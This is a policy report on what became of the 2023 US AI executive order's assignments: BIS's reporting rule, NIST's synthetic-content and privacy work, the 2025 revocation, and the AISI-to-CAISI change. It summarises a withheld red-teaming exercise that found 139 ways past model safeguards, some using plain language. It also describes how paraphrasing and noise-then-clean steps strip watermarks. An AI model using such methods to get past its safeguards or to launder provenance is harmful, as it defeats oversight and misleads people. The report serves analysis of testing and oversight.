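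The red-teaming item in BIS's proposed rule also omits NIST's guidance, referring only to "relevant AI red-team testing". This made practical sense in September 2024, when NIST had only a first draft, because BIS could finish its rule without waiting for NIST. But the rule would have set no common standard for the tests. BIS could have asked companies to follow NIST's guidance when it sent its questions, but the rule did not require BIS to do so.

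BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the formula above, so a developer could not halve its total by counting the pair as one. The proposal was less clear about how to count computation for models trained in stages. The order's threshold applied to all the computation used to train a model, but BIS's applied to "any AI model training run". If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ for later training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold, although neither stage would exceed it alone. BIS's definition of training includes both stages, but the text does not explicitly require developers to add them together.

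BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The general threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". BIS expected the survey to take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, this would average 333 hours each, or about two months of full-time work for one person.

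BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called for a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outside parties could also report. The proposal relied on each company to describe its own conduct. Such a channel could have addressed this basic weakness, since an employee or an independent evaluator might know about a failed test that the company had left out.

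### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty could bind companies only if a statute authorised it, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to act to ensure that US industry can supply what the national defence needs. One provision allows the president to require reports and records that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. It also permits studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had already delegated this power to Commerce, where BIS used it to survey important industries.

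The government's best argument was that the Act's text is broad enough to cover these reports. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security as well as military production. In its proposal, BIS pointed out that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and security software already used AI, and argued that they would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. To plan for this, BIS said, the government had to know who was building these models and whether they would be available, reliable and protected from theft or manipulation by an enemy. Reliability mattered because a faulty model in a weapon could kill people. BIS justified the questions about weapons and self-replication by saying that the country had to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models.

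The best argument against the duty is that the Act is meant to secure supplies. The risk that a public chatbot could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is mainly a matter of public safety, and most of the models were commercial products that the armed forces had not ordered. If the government may demand safety tests because an industry might one day matter to defence, it could do the same to almost any industry. BIS's earlier surveys had mostly asked about topics such as employment, finances and supply chains. A critic could also argue that quarterly reports with no end date look more like continuous supervision than a study of an industry.

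Two Supreme Court decisions would have helped a challenger. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress had not mentioned AI models in the Act's reporting provision. The government could have replied that the rule did not decide a question of vast significance, because it prohibited nothing and would burden at most about 15 wealthy companies.

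No court appears to have ruled on the question. The government probably had the better case on the January 2024 survey, which was a single request and closely resembled BIS's established work. Its case for asking who held the weights and how well they were protected was also fairly strong. The permanent rule was more open to legal challenge, particularly its open-ended fourth item. Congress could have removed most of this uncertainty through legislation, but it did not pass any before the order was revoked.

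### Never finalised, and apparently not withdrawn

The reporting rule seemed close to completion shortly before the change of president. The autumn 2024 edition of the federal regulatory agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules agencies are working on, listed it at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

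The revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the rule but left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order that delegated its powers. BIS could therefore have continued if the new administration had wanted it to, but there is no sign that it did. In September 2025, more than seven months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) showed the rule still at the final rule stage in the spring 2025 edition of the agenda. The listing is weak evidence of active work, since agencies can carry old items from one edition to the next.

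Later documents do not settle the rule's formal status. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 omits it, but the statement names only three of BIS's planned rules. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists several rules that Commerce had withdrawn, but not the reporting rule. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so it could have omitted the reporting rule even if BIS had withdrawn it.

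As of December 2026, BIS has not finalised the rule and does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. Developers have no duty to send the quarterly reports, because a proposed rule is not binding. Whether BIS withdrew the proposal matters only if a future administration wants to revive the plan. If BIS did withdraw it, the agency would normally have to publish a new proposal and invite comments again. If it did not, it could try to finish the existing one, but a new round of comments would be safer because BIS based so much of its explanation on an order that has since been revoked.

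Two labels in later agendas could also mislead readers looking for the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that "completed" actions include withdrawn rules as well as finished ones. "Long-term" means an agency is still developing a rule but expects to take no action on it in the next 12 months.

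BIS could abandon the reporting proposal by doing nothing, because it had never become a regulation. Another Biden-era rule, the AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips, was already in force, so BIS stopped enforcing it and planned a new rule to rescind it formally. Since then, developers have faced state transparency laws and, from June 2026, a voluntary federal arrangement for early access to their models.

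## Synthetic content, privacy and the remaining assignments, 2024 to 2025

While BIS worked on its reporting rule, NIST and its parent department were carrying out the 2023 order's less prominent assignments, on synthetic content, privacy, standards, test tools and DNA screening. On 30 October 2024, a year after the order, the White House announced that agencies had "completed on schedule" every action due by then. The claim was generous, because two of the NIST documents it counted were still drafts. Several assignments also had later stages that agencies had not reached.

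### Synthetic content: a report, then guidance

Section 4.5 of the order set out a sequence of tasks (Federal Register, 2023). After sending the White House its report on synthetic content, Commerce had 180 days to develop guidance on existing tools. OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content, so that the public could trust official photographs, videos and statements. Finally, the council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider amending them.

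If each office had finished on the last day allowed, the report would have arrived on 26 June 2024, the guidance on 23 December and OMB's instructions on 21 June 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

NIST published a draft of NIST AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* says the draft would inform the Commerce Secretary's report to the White House. By 9 October, NIST had prepared a memo from the Secretary and was still finishing a detailed report. NIST published the final version of the draft on 20 November. The law firm Covington & Burling's summary, *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2024), treats it as fulfilling the first step.

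Commerce appears never to have completed the second step, issuing separate guidance, and OMB does not appear to have issued labelling instructions. AI 100-4 repeats the order's wording for the first step, the report, and surveys techniques without recommending which ones an organisation should adopt. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a saved web page, could mislead readers by calling it the agency's "first synthetic content guidance report". *NSA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Content Credentials* (Edwards, 2025) reports on advice about one kind of signed metadata, but that advice came from the National Security Agency and foreign partners, and the order had given the task to Commerce.

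### What changed between the draft and the final version

NIST's final *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (November 2024) is more cautious than the April draft. NIST added a warning that researchers had not fully examined how well many of the techniques work, and that most might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices. It also narrowed the subject by removing asserting ownership of content from its list of the techniques' purposes and copyright problems from its list of synthetic content's harms.

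NIST also changed where it sent readers for guidance on red-teaming. In April, it referred them to forthcoming guidelines on evaluating and red-teaming generative AI and dual-use foundation models, but in November it referred them to the misuse-risk draft. NIST therefore seems to have planned a document closer to the red-teaming guidelines that the order required, and then to have replaced it with the misuse-risk draft.

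### Watermarks

A watermark puts information into the content itself by slightly changing the pixels, sounds or words. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photograph, and others are hidden and need a detector. A hidden watermark may show only that it is present, or it may carry data such as the name of the model.

One method watermarks text as a language model writes it. Before each word, or part of a word, the software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then nudges the model towards green words. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If each list holds half of the vocabulary, 200 words of ordinary text would contain about 100 green words, give or take seven. A text of that length with 140 green words would almost certainly have the watermark.

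The method works only when the model has a choice of words. If a user asks a model to complete "1 + 1 =", there is only one good answer, so the software cannot hide a signal in it. The signal is also easy to remove from short texts. In research that NIST cites, repeated paraphrasing by another model cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words. In more practical tests, paraphrasing only slightly affected detection in texts longer than about 400 words, because a longer text repeats the signal more often.

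Images have more room for a watermark signal, but researchers have removed most kinds of image watermark too. They have proved mathematically that adding noise to an image and then cleaning it up can reliably destroy watermarks that make small changes to a finished image. Watermarks added while the model generates the image may be more secure, though attackers have defeated at least one method of this kind.

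Attackers can also forge watermarks. Putting a company's watermark on abusive images could damage the company's reputation, and if forgeries became common, people would stop trusting watermarks. In one experiment, researchers generated text with their own model, and detectors attributed it to a different model 80% of the time.

Developers must also decide who can check for a watermark. If they publish the detector, anyone can use it, but attackers can keep editing a file until the detector no longer finds the watermark. If they keep it private, attackers learn less, but the public has to rely on developers to check files and may need a different service for each one. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can usually switch off the watermarking software, because it is normally separate from the model.

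### Signed metadata

Metadata is information attached to a file, such as when, where and with what tool someone made it. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but a digital signature makes changes detectable. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the file and its metadata, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. The check fails if someone alters the file or its metadata after signing.

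The best-known specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A news photographer's camera could sign a picture when she takes it, and editing software could add a signed record of each change. Readers could then see the picture's history.

Signed metadata can hold much more detail than most watermarks, but it is easier to lose. Many social media sites remove metadata when users upload files, partly to protect privacy, and raw text loses it when someone copies and pastes. NIST therefore suggests using both, so that a durable watermark can remain when a file loses its metadata.

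A valid signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have been mistaken or lying. A thief could also extract the secret key from a camera and use it to sign fakes. And a photographer working under a repressive government may have good reasons not to attach her name and location to a picture.

### Detection without a mark

If content has no watermark or metadata, analysts can look for signs that AI generated it, such as mismatched reflections in a person's eyes, unusual pixel patterns or very predictable wording. Of the three approaches, only this one works without the creator's cooperation, but it is also the least dependable. Detectors work best on content from the generators they were trained on, so developers have to update them as new generators appear.

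Detector accuracy varied widely in the studies in AI 100-4. One 2023 paper found that detectors were right 61% to 70% of the time on images from unfamiliar generators, compared with about 50% for guessing on a balanced test. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 99% for video and from 50% to well above 90% for audio. Several studies found that text detectors did little better than chance on short passages. These figures predate the generators of 2026, so they are a poor guide to current performance.

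Even a detector with good accuracy can mislead. NIST asks whether it is enough for a detector to catch 80% of synthetic content while wrongly flagging 1% of human work. If a university ran such a detector on 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI, it would flag 400 of those and 95 of the 9,500 written by students, so about one accusation in five would be false. Non-native English speakers would face a higher risk, because detectors more often mistake their writing for AI output.

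### Labels and abusive images

All three techniques depend on how people read the label. In one experiment, people who saw that a file's provenance information was incomplete trusted the content less than people who saw no provenance information, even when the content was honest. A faulty label could therefore do more harm than having no label. People may also take "AI-generated" to mean "false" and assume that everything without the label is true.

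Labeling images as synthetic does little for the victims of child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, who suffer whether or not viewers know an image is synthetic. NIST therefore concentrates on prevention. Developers can remove such images from training data, block requests and outputs, and share digital fingerprints of known images so that websites can stop them from spreading. Each measure has gaps. Filters cannot detect whether an adult consented, and developers had no legal immunity if their red-teaming produced illegal images of children.

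NIST concluded that there is "no silver bullet" and that these techniques also need social measures. The evidence supports this, but the conclusion gives an organisation little idea of what to do first. The missing second step could have helped, for example by naming a minimum combination of techniques for government photographs.

NIST kept AI 100-4 (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) after the revocation and updated the report's publication record on 9 February 2026. Related work had begun before the change of president. NIST asked outsiders for research ideas in October 2024, and in November members of an international network of AI safety institutes committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, according to Covington & Burling. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed a narrower part of the subject, synthetic media in the legal system (Paul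 Hastings, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*). Some states have passed their own provenance laws.

### Differential privacy

Under differential privacy, the subject of section 9(b), no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with another that is identical except for one person's data. Here e is about 2.718, and the operator chooses ε (epsilon). At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1 times, so the result reveals almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data. At ε = 1 it is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a limit. A smaller ε requires more noise. A hospital that publishes its number of diabetes patients would typically change the figure by about 10 at ε = 0.1 and by about 1 at ε = 1. The values add up across releases, so two releases at ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of ε = 2.

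A low ε can still be misleading if the guarantee covers the wrong unit. Suppose the hospital promises ε = 0.5 for each visit rather than each patient. For a patient with 20 visits, the combined ε could reach 10, so the guarantee would give almost no protection to the people with the most sensitive records. An agency comparing two products therefore has to check what unit each one protects as well as its ε.

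NIST published its draft guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, SP 800-226, on 11 December 2023, six weeks after the order. The final version was due by 29 October 2024. On 9 October, NIST called it "due out soon", and three weeks later the White House listed the guidelines among the year's accomplishments. NIST did not publish the final version until March 2025, after the order was revoked. It does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the guidelines since.

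### The plan for global standards

Section 11(b) required a plan for promoting AI standards abroad. NIST published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5) on 26 July 2024, the day it was due. The plan covers consensus standards, which companies, governments and researchers negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The order suggested starting with terminology, data practices, ways to verify that a system is trustworthy, and risk management.

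The US government can send experts to these bodies and argue for its approach, but it cannot dictate the results. The plan's value therefore depended on what agencies did next. A follow-up report to the President on those actions was due on 22 January 2025, though the White House had said the previous October that NIST would report in 90 days, which would have been 28 January. No such report appears to be public, but the order did not require Commerce to publish it.

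### Dioptra and ARIA

NIST's main contribution to the test environments the order called for was Dioptra, free open-source software it released in July 2024. A user chooses a model, a dataset and a type of attack, and Dioptra measures how much the attack worsens the model's performance. A company could use it, for instance, to check a supplier's claim that an image classifier withstands tampering. It does not measure whether a powerful model could help someone build a weapon, which was the subject of the misuse-risk draft. Because the code is open source, people who have copies can keep using them whatever happens to the programme.

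NIST launched ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in May 2024 to study what happens when people use AI systems. It combines tests of what a model can do, red-teaming, and field tests with ordinary users. In one pilot scenario, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a harmless substitute for protecting confidential information. NIST also ran its 2024 red-teaming event through ARIA.

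NIST met the order's deadline for an evaluation initiative by launching ARIA. The order set no date for finished benchmarks, so none were overdue when it was revoked.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The White House science office's screening framework was supposed to inform NIST's technical work with industry, but the framework and the start of that work had the same deadline, 27 April 2024. NIST began early, announcing an agreement in February 2024 with a non-profit research consortium to develop safety tools for synthetic biology. In October, NIST staff were still working on standards and good practice for screening.

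The science office issued its framework in spring 2024, asking companies that make DNA to screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer was. The framework was voluntary for these companies, but the government planned to require scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that followed it, starting in 2025.

On 5 May 2025, in an order on the safety of biological research, President Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He kept the principle that federally funded scientists must use companies that screen, and added stronger enforcement, including the possible loss of federal funding for up to five years. He also required the framework to be reviewed at least every four years. The order strengthened the policy on paper but left laboratories and suppliers waiting for the new rules. The science office missed its August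 2025 deadline, and it is unclear whether it has since finished a replacement.

### Which assignments outlasted the order

| Assignment | Position on 20 January 2025 | What remained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic content | Final report | Commerce guidance, then OMB instructions | Apparently neither appeared |
| Differential privacy | Draft | Final guidelines | NIST published them in March 2025 |
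| Global standards | Final plan | Report to the President | No public report |
| Test environments and evaluation | Dioptra released, ARIA under way | No dated product | No deadline to miss |
| DNA screening | Framework issued, NIST's work with industry under way | Funding condition and technical standards | A new order required a revised framework |

It is unclear what became of the guidelines the order required to help agencies manage their own AI. They were due 90 days after OMB's March 2024 guidance, but NIST did not include them in its October 2024 list of completed and continuing work.

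Most of the assignments that called for a single product in 2024 produced it, and NIST kept the results. Assignments that required a series of steps did worse, partly because a delay of a few months at the start could push the later steps past the end of Biden's presidency.

NIST could still publish the differential privacy guidelines after the order was revoked, because the technical document was nearly finished and NIST could issue it alone. But the guidance on synthetic content required Commerce to coordinate with OMB, and the report on standards was meant for the president, who had just cancelled the request for it. DNA screening also depended on other offices, but the new president issued his own instruction on it.

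## The revocation of January 2025 and the documents held back

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump revoked the 2023 order. Three days later he told officials to find the actions agencies had taken under it and to undo any that conflicted with his own AI policy. He did not withdraw any NIST document by name. NIST held back a finished report on an October 2024 red-teaming event, and people familiar with the matter attributed this to worry about a clash with the incoming administration.

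### Executive Orders 14148 and 14179

Trump revoked the AI order through Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It cancelled 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, a follow-up order of March 2025. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI, so the order gives no specific reason for this revocation.

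Trump left two documents that mattered to NIST off the list. One was Executive Order 14028, the 2021 cybersecurity order behind NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The other was the national security memorandum of October 2024, which had directed AISI to write guidance on dual-use foundation models. The memorandum stayed in place for the time being, but section 3(c) required the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind.

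Section 3(b) concerns the work that agencies had already done. It required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review every federal action under the 78 revoked documents and take steps to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate", but it gave no criteria for deciding what was appropriate.

He supplied one for AI on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives officials 180 days to write an action plan. Section 5, in the full text that the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, sets out a procedure for the old order's results:

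1. The president's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies took under the 2023 order.
2. Together with the agencies, they identify any that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to" the new policy.
3. The heads of the agencies suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where this is appropriate and lawful.
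4. If an agency cannot finish this immediately, officials grant every exemption that the existing rules allow in the meantime.

The test is broad because it covers any action that "may be" inconsistent with a policy of dominance. The order's first section also calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An official might have applied that phrase to the Generative AI Profile's advice on harmful bias. The secure development profile helps companies protect their models from theft, so it would have been much harder to describe as an obstacle to American leadership.

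The only deadline in Section 5 gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The three advisers had no deadline for their review and did not have to publish the results, and no list of the actions they identified appears to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the advisers read the Generative AI Profile and accepted it or never looked at it.

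### What a revocation can change

A valid executive order has the force of law and does not expire when the president who signed it leaves office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Without a revocation, Trump's agencies would still have had to carry out Biden's instructions. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order by signing a new one. The service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule on what federal contractors must tell workers about unions. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

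Revoking an executive order ends the president's instruction but does not undo what an agency has already finished. The law firm Venable (2016) wrote before an earlier change of president that final agency actions "remain in full force and effect" until someone revokes or amends them, and that a president cannot invalidate them by executive order alone. Trump's second order is consistent with this, because it told OMB to revise its two memoranda, which would have been unnecessary if they had lapsed with the 2023 order.

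Agencies can be slow to replace finished work because they usually review what they have before deciding what to change. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums* warned government contractors that new rules had sometimes come months or years after an executive order.

Statutes also limited what the orders could do. Both of Trump's orders contain a standard clause preserving the authority that agencies have by law, so NIST kept its powers under the National AI Initiative Act and the Commerce Department kept its powers under the Defense Production Act. Courts often judge disputes over presidential power by Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion, under which the president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. If the White House had told NIST to abolish the AI RMF, it would have been acting against the will of Congress,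 which requires the framework. Section 5 did not apply to the AI RMF in any case, because the framework predates the 2023 order. The Generative AI Profile has less protection because no statute requires it.

### A final document, a draft and a proposed rule

The Generative AI Profile had been final for nearly six months when Trump revoked the order. Its text, number and voluntary status stayed the same afterwards. If the section 5 review had found the profile to be an obstacle, NIST would still have had to withdraw or revise it separately. There was no exemption to grant in the meantime, because nobody was required to follow the profile.

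The revocation did more damage to the links between NIST's guidance and other agencies. For example, officials no longer had instructions to work towards mandatory guidelines based on the AI RMF for the safety of critical infrastructure. The profile itself did not change, but the AI RMF, its parent framework, had lost one of its likelier routes to becoming compulsory.

Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, predicted at the time that the order's finished recommendations and reports would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The prediction proved correct for NIST's final documents.

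The misuse-risk draft was in a weaker position because NIST was still collecting comments on it. The revocation did not withdraw the draft or forbid NIST to finish it. Besides the 2023 order, AISI had cited the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force, and the national security memorandum, which was under review. NIST could therefore have completed the document lawfully, but the 2023 order no longer required it to, and the text was still a draft in December 2026.

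A memorandum freezing new regulations, which Trump also signed on 20 January, may have made the work harder to finish. As quoted by NAFSA, an association for international education, it told agencies not to "propose or issue any rule in any manner" until one of the new president's appointees had approved it. The text in the Federal Register counts guidance documents as rules and takes its definition of them from a 2019 executive order. That definition covers statements intended to affect the behaviour of regulated parties, and NIST regulates nobody, so it is debatable whether the freeze applied to NIST's technical guidance. NIST published its final guidelines on differential privacy that March, so either the freeze did not cover them or an appointee approved them.

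Trump clearly meant to freeze documents like BIS's proposed reporting rule, which BIS could not issue without an appointee's approval. The revocation did not withdraw the proposal, and no developer's duties changed that day because the rule had never taken effect. The mandatory survey of January 2024 rested on the Defense Production Act, so the revocation did not by itself release companies from answering it, though probably few answers were still outstanding a year later.

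### The red-teaming event of October 2024

The report that NIST held back described a practical test of the Generative AI Profile. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI systems, ran the test after an online qualifying round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes both rounds from the organisers' perspective.

The qualifier ran in September and October 2024 in partnership with NIST's ARIA programme. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models break their rules in everyday settings, for example by persuading a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. The organisers then chose a red team from the 30 highest scorers for a second round at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia, from 24 to 26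 October. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this second round to Humane Intelligence and an "undisclosed" government partner. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of an August 2025 WIRED story, identifies the round as part of ARIA.

The Decoder reported that about 40 AI researchers took part. The organisers' figure is 30, and The Decoder's may be higher because it includes people who did not come through the qualifier. "Researchers" is also a loose description, since one person who qualified has a doctorate in the humanities. That person wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that plain language, without any technical attack, could often get round a system's safeguards. This supports the Generative AI Profile's advice to include people other than technical specialists in red teams.

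Four companies supplied systems to attack and sent representatives to the event: Meta, with its Llama language model; Anote, which offers a platform for building AI models; Synthesia, which makes video avatars; and Robust Intelligence, a security company that is now part of Cisco. The testers worked in two teams. They first tried to make each system produce forbidden outputs in six categories of risk, half the number in the profile. They then judged how useful those categories had been as a guide to testing.

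The teams found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. Some led the systems to disclose personal data, and others led them to help with hacking or other dangerous activities. One model's protections were weaker in some languages other than English. The total is hard to interpret without the report, because the public accounts do not give the number of attempts, the severity of each failure or a breakdown by system.

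Participants had mixed views of the profile and found some of its risk categories too vague to use in practice. Vague categories are a predictable problem for testers, who have to decide whether a particular answer counts as a failure. For example, an avatar generator might produce a video of a politician making a joke the politician never made. The profile's entry on information integrity covers misleading content but has no rule for separating satire from deception, so two testers could score the same video differently.

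Kennedy and colleagues had designed the exercise partly in response to critics who considered popular lists of AI risks too general to apply in a particular setting, so the organisers had some reason to expect this result. NIST had also written the profile mainly to help organisations manage risk, and a company can plan for a broad category without deciding every borderline case. Still, the criticism came from people who had tried to use the profile on real products, and NIST could have used their feedback to write clearer definitions.

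### Why NIST did not publish the report

The Decoder reports that several people familiar with the matter told WIRED the findings stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to past political pressure on climate change and tobacco research. The Department of Commerce and NIST declined to comment.

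In September 2025, one participant wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report "we wrote" had never appeared, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. People with less direct knowledge offered other explanations. An anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

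The word "incoming" suggests that officials decided before 20 January, before Trump had issued either order. If so, they were anticipating the new president's wishes, and the section 5 review did not cause the decision, though it may have discouraged anyone from reversing it. Their fear was reasonable, since the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. But the plan also called for testing much like the work in the unpublished report, so the officials may have overestimated how unwelcome the findings would be.

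The political explanation is plausible but depends on anonymous sources, and two facts complicate it. NIST released the second misuse-risk draft on 15 January, so it was not holding back all its work on dangerous AI. The red-teaming report also described weaknesses in the products of companies that had volunteered for the test, which might have slowed its release under any president.

It is unclear whether NIST has published the report since. In June 2026, the programme's list of documents, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, did not include it. This is only weak evidence that the report was still unpublished, because the list also omitted a related report that NIST had published by then.

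### The ARIA report that did appear

That related report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), came out on 13 November 2025, almost ten months into Trump's second term. It describes the wider ARIA pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

Besides the television scenario, NIST used two harmless stand-ins for real risks. A meal planner that ignored a user's allergies represented the risks of personalised AI, including harmful bias, and a travel adviser that invented landmarks represented confident falsehoods. In the published examples, NIST (2025) labels the applications A, B and C instead of naming them. These choices made the report much less sensitive than an account of how to defeat the safeguards of four known products.

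The results also show why red-teaming alone may not be enough. NIST combined its annotators' and testers' judgements into scores out of 10, where a higher score means greater risk. One meal planner scored 3.39 in red-teaming and 2.80 in ordinary use, but 6.30 on a fixed set of prompts, which included requests to allow for a nut allergy and for coeliac disease. In each of the three examples, the application's overall score is the worst of its three test scores, so a good result on one test does not offset a bad one on another.

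Reva Schwartz was the first author of the 2024 plan for the ARIA pilot and a main author of the Generative AI Profile, but is not listed as an author of the pilot report. By October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues listed Schwartz at Civitaas Insights, a private company. It is unclear when and why Schwartz left NIST, so the departure is not good evidence that the revocation drove people out. NIST did lose someone who knew both the profile and the programme that had tested it, but others continued the work, and NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style tests in September 2026.

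### Changes to NIST's web pages

NIST tracked its work under the 2023 order on a single web page. A saved copy lists nine assignments, with links to NIST's final reports, drafts and related announcements. By July 2026, NIST had cut the page to one sentence giving the dates when Biden issued the order and Trump rescinded it.

On 21 January 2025, the day after the revocation, NIST created its page on the mandates for its AI work. The page now marks the 2023 order as rescinded, and the March 2026 version also lists two orders that Trump signed in his first term. Listing them was a sensible way to present the agency to a new administration, since they had also shaped NIST's AI work.

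NIST left some references to the revoked order online. In July 2025 its site still had a page for its fact sheet on the order's assignments. An August 2024 press release about AISI, which NIST updated on 4 February 2025, was still online in June 2026 and linked the institute's creation to Biden's order.

The documents kept their own pages, so anyone who knew a title or number could still find them. But readers who followed an old link to the page about the order would no longer find any mention of the Generative AI Profile or the secure development profile. They would need the saved copy to see which documents NIST had produced for each assignment.

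## NIST's AI guidance from February 2025 to May 2026

For about six months after the revocation, NIST had no new list of AI tasks. It finished some earlier work, such as the guidelines on differential privacy, while officials wrote the action plan that President Trump had ordered in January. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its mission in June 2025, and the White House published the plan in July. Under the plan, NIST continued and expanded its model evaluations. The plan narrowed NIST's task on synthetic content to deepfakes in legal evidence, and no one directed the agency to finish the red-teaming guidelines.

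### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the new mission, which the table compares with the one the department announced for AISI in November 2023.

| Subject | AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
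|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
| Guidelines | Develop standards for testing models | Write guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Evaluations | Evaluate "the most advanced AI models" | Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security |
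| Foreign AI | No stated task | Compare US and adversary systems, and check the latter for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Support Commerce's duties under the 2023 order | Develop and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Cooperate with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and seek US dominance of AI standards |
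| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | No stated task |
| Researchers | Provide test environments | No stated task |

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified as national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". AISI had never issued a binding standard, and its main guidance for developers, the misuse-risk draft, was voluntary and unfinished. The change therefore did not remove any legal duty from companies.

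CAISI's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", and the department gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These overlap with two of the three dangers in the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The third, a model that evades human control, is not among the examples. The final Generative AI Profile and both misuse-risk drafts had already left it out.

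### What the Action Plan asked of NIST

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In slides for an advisory committee the following March, NIST (2026) counted more than 25 recommended actions that name the agency. The full text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), sets no dates for NIST's documents. This makes it hard to tell whether a task is progressing slowly or has been abandoned, whereas anyone could check whether NIST had met the deadlines in the 2023 order.

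| Action Plan item | Closest earlier assignment | What changed |
|---|---|---|
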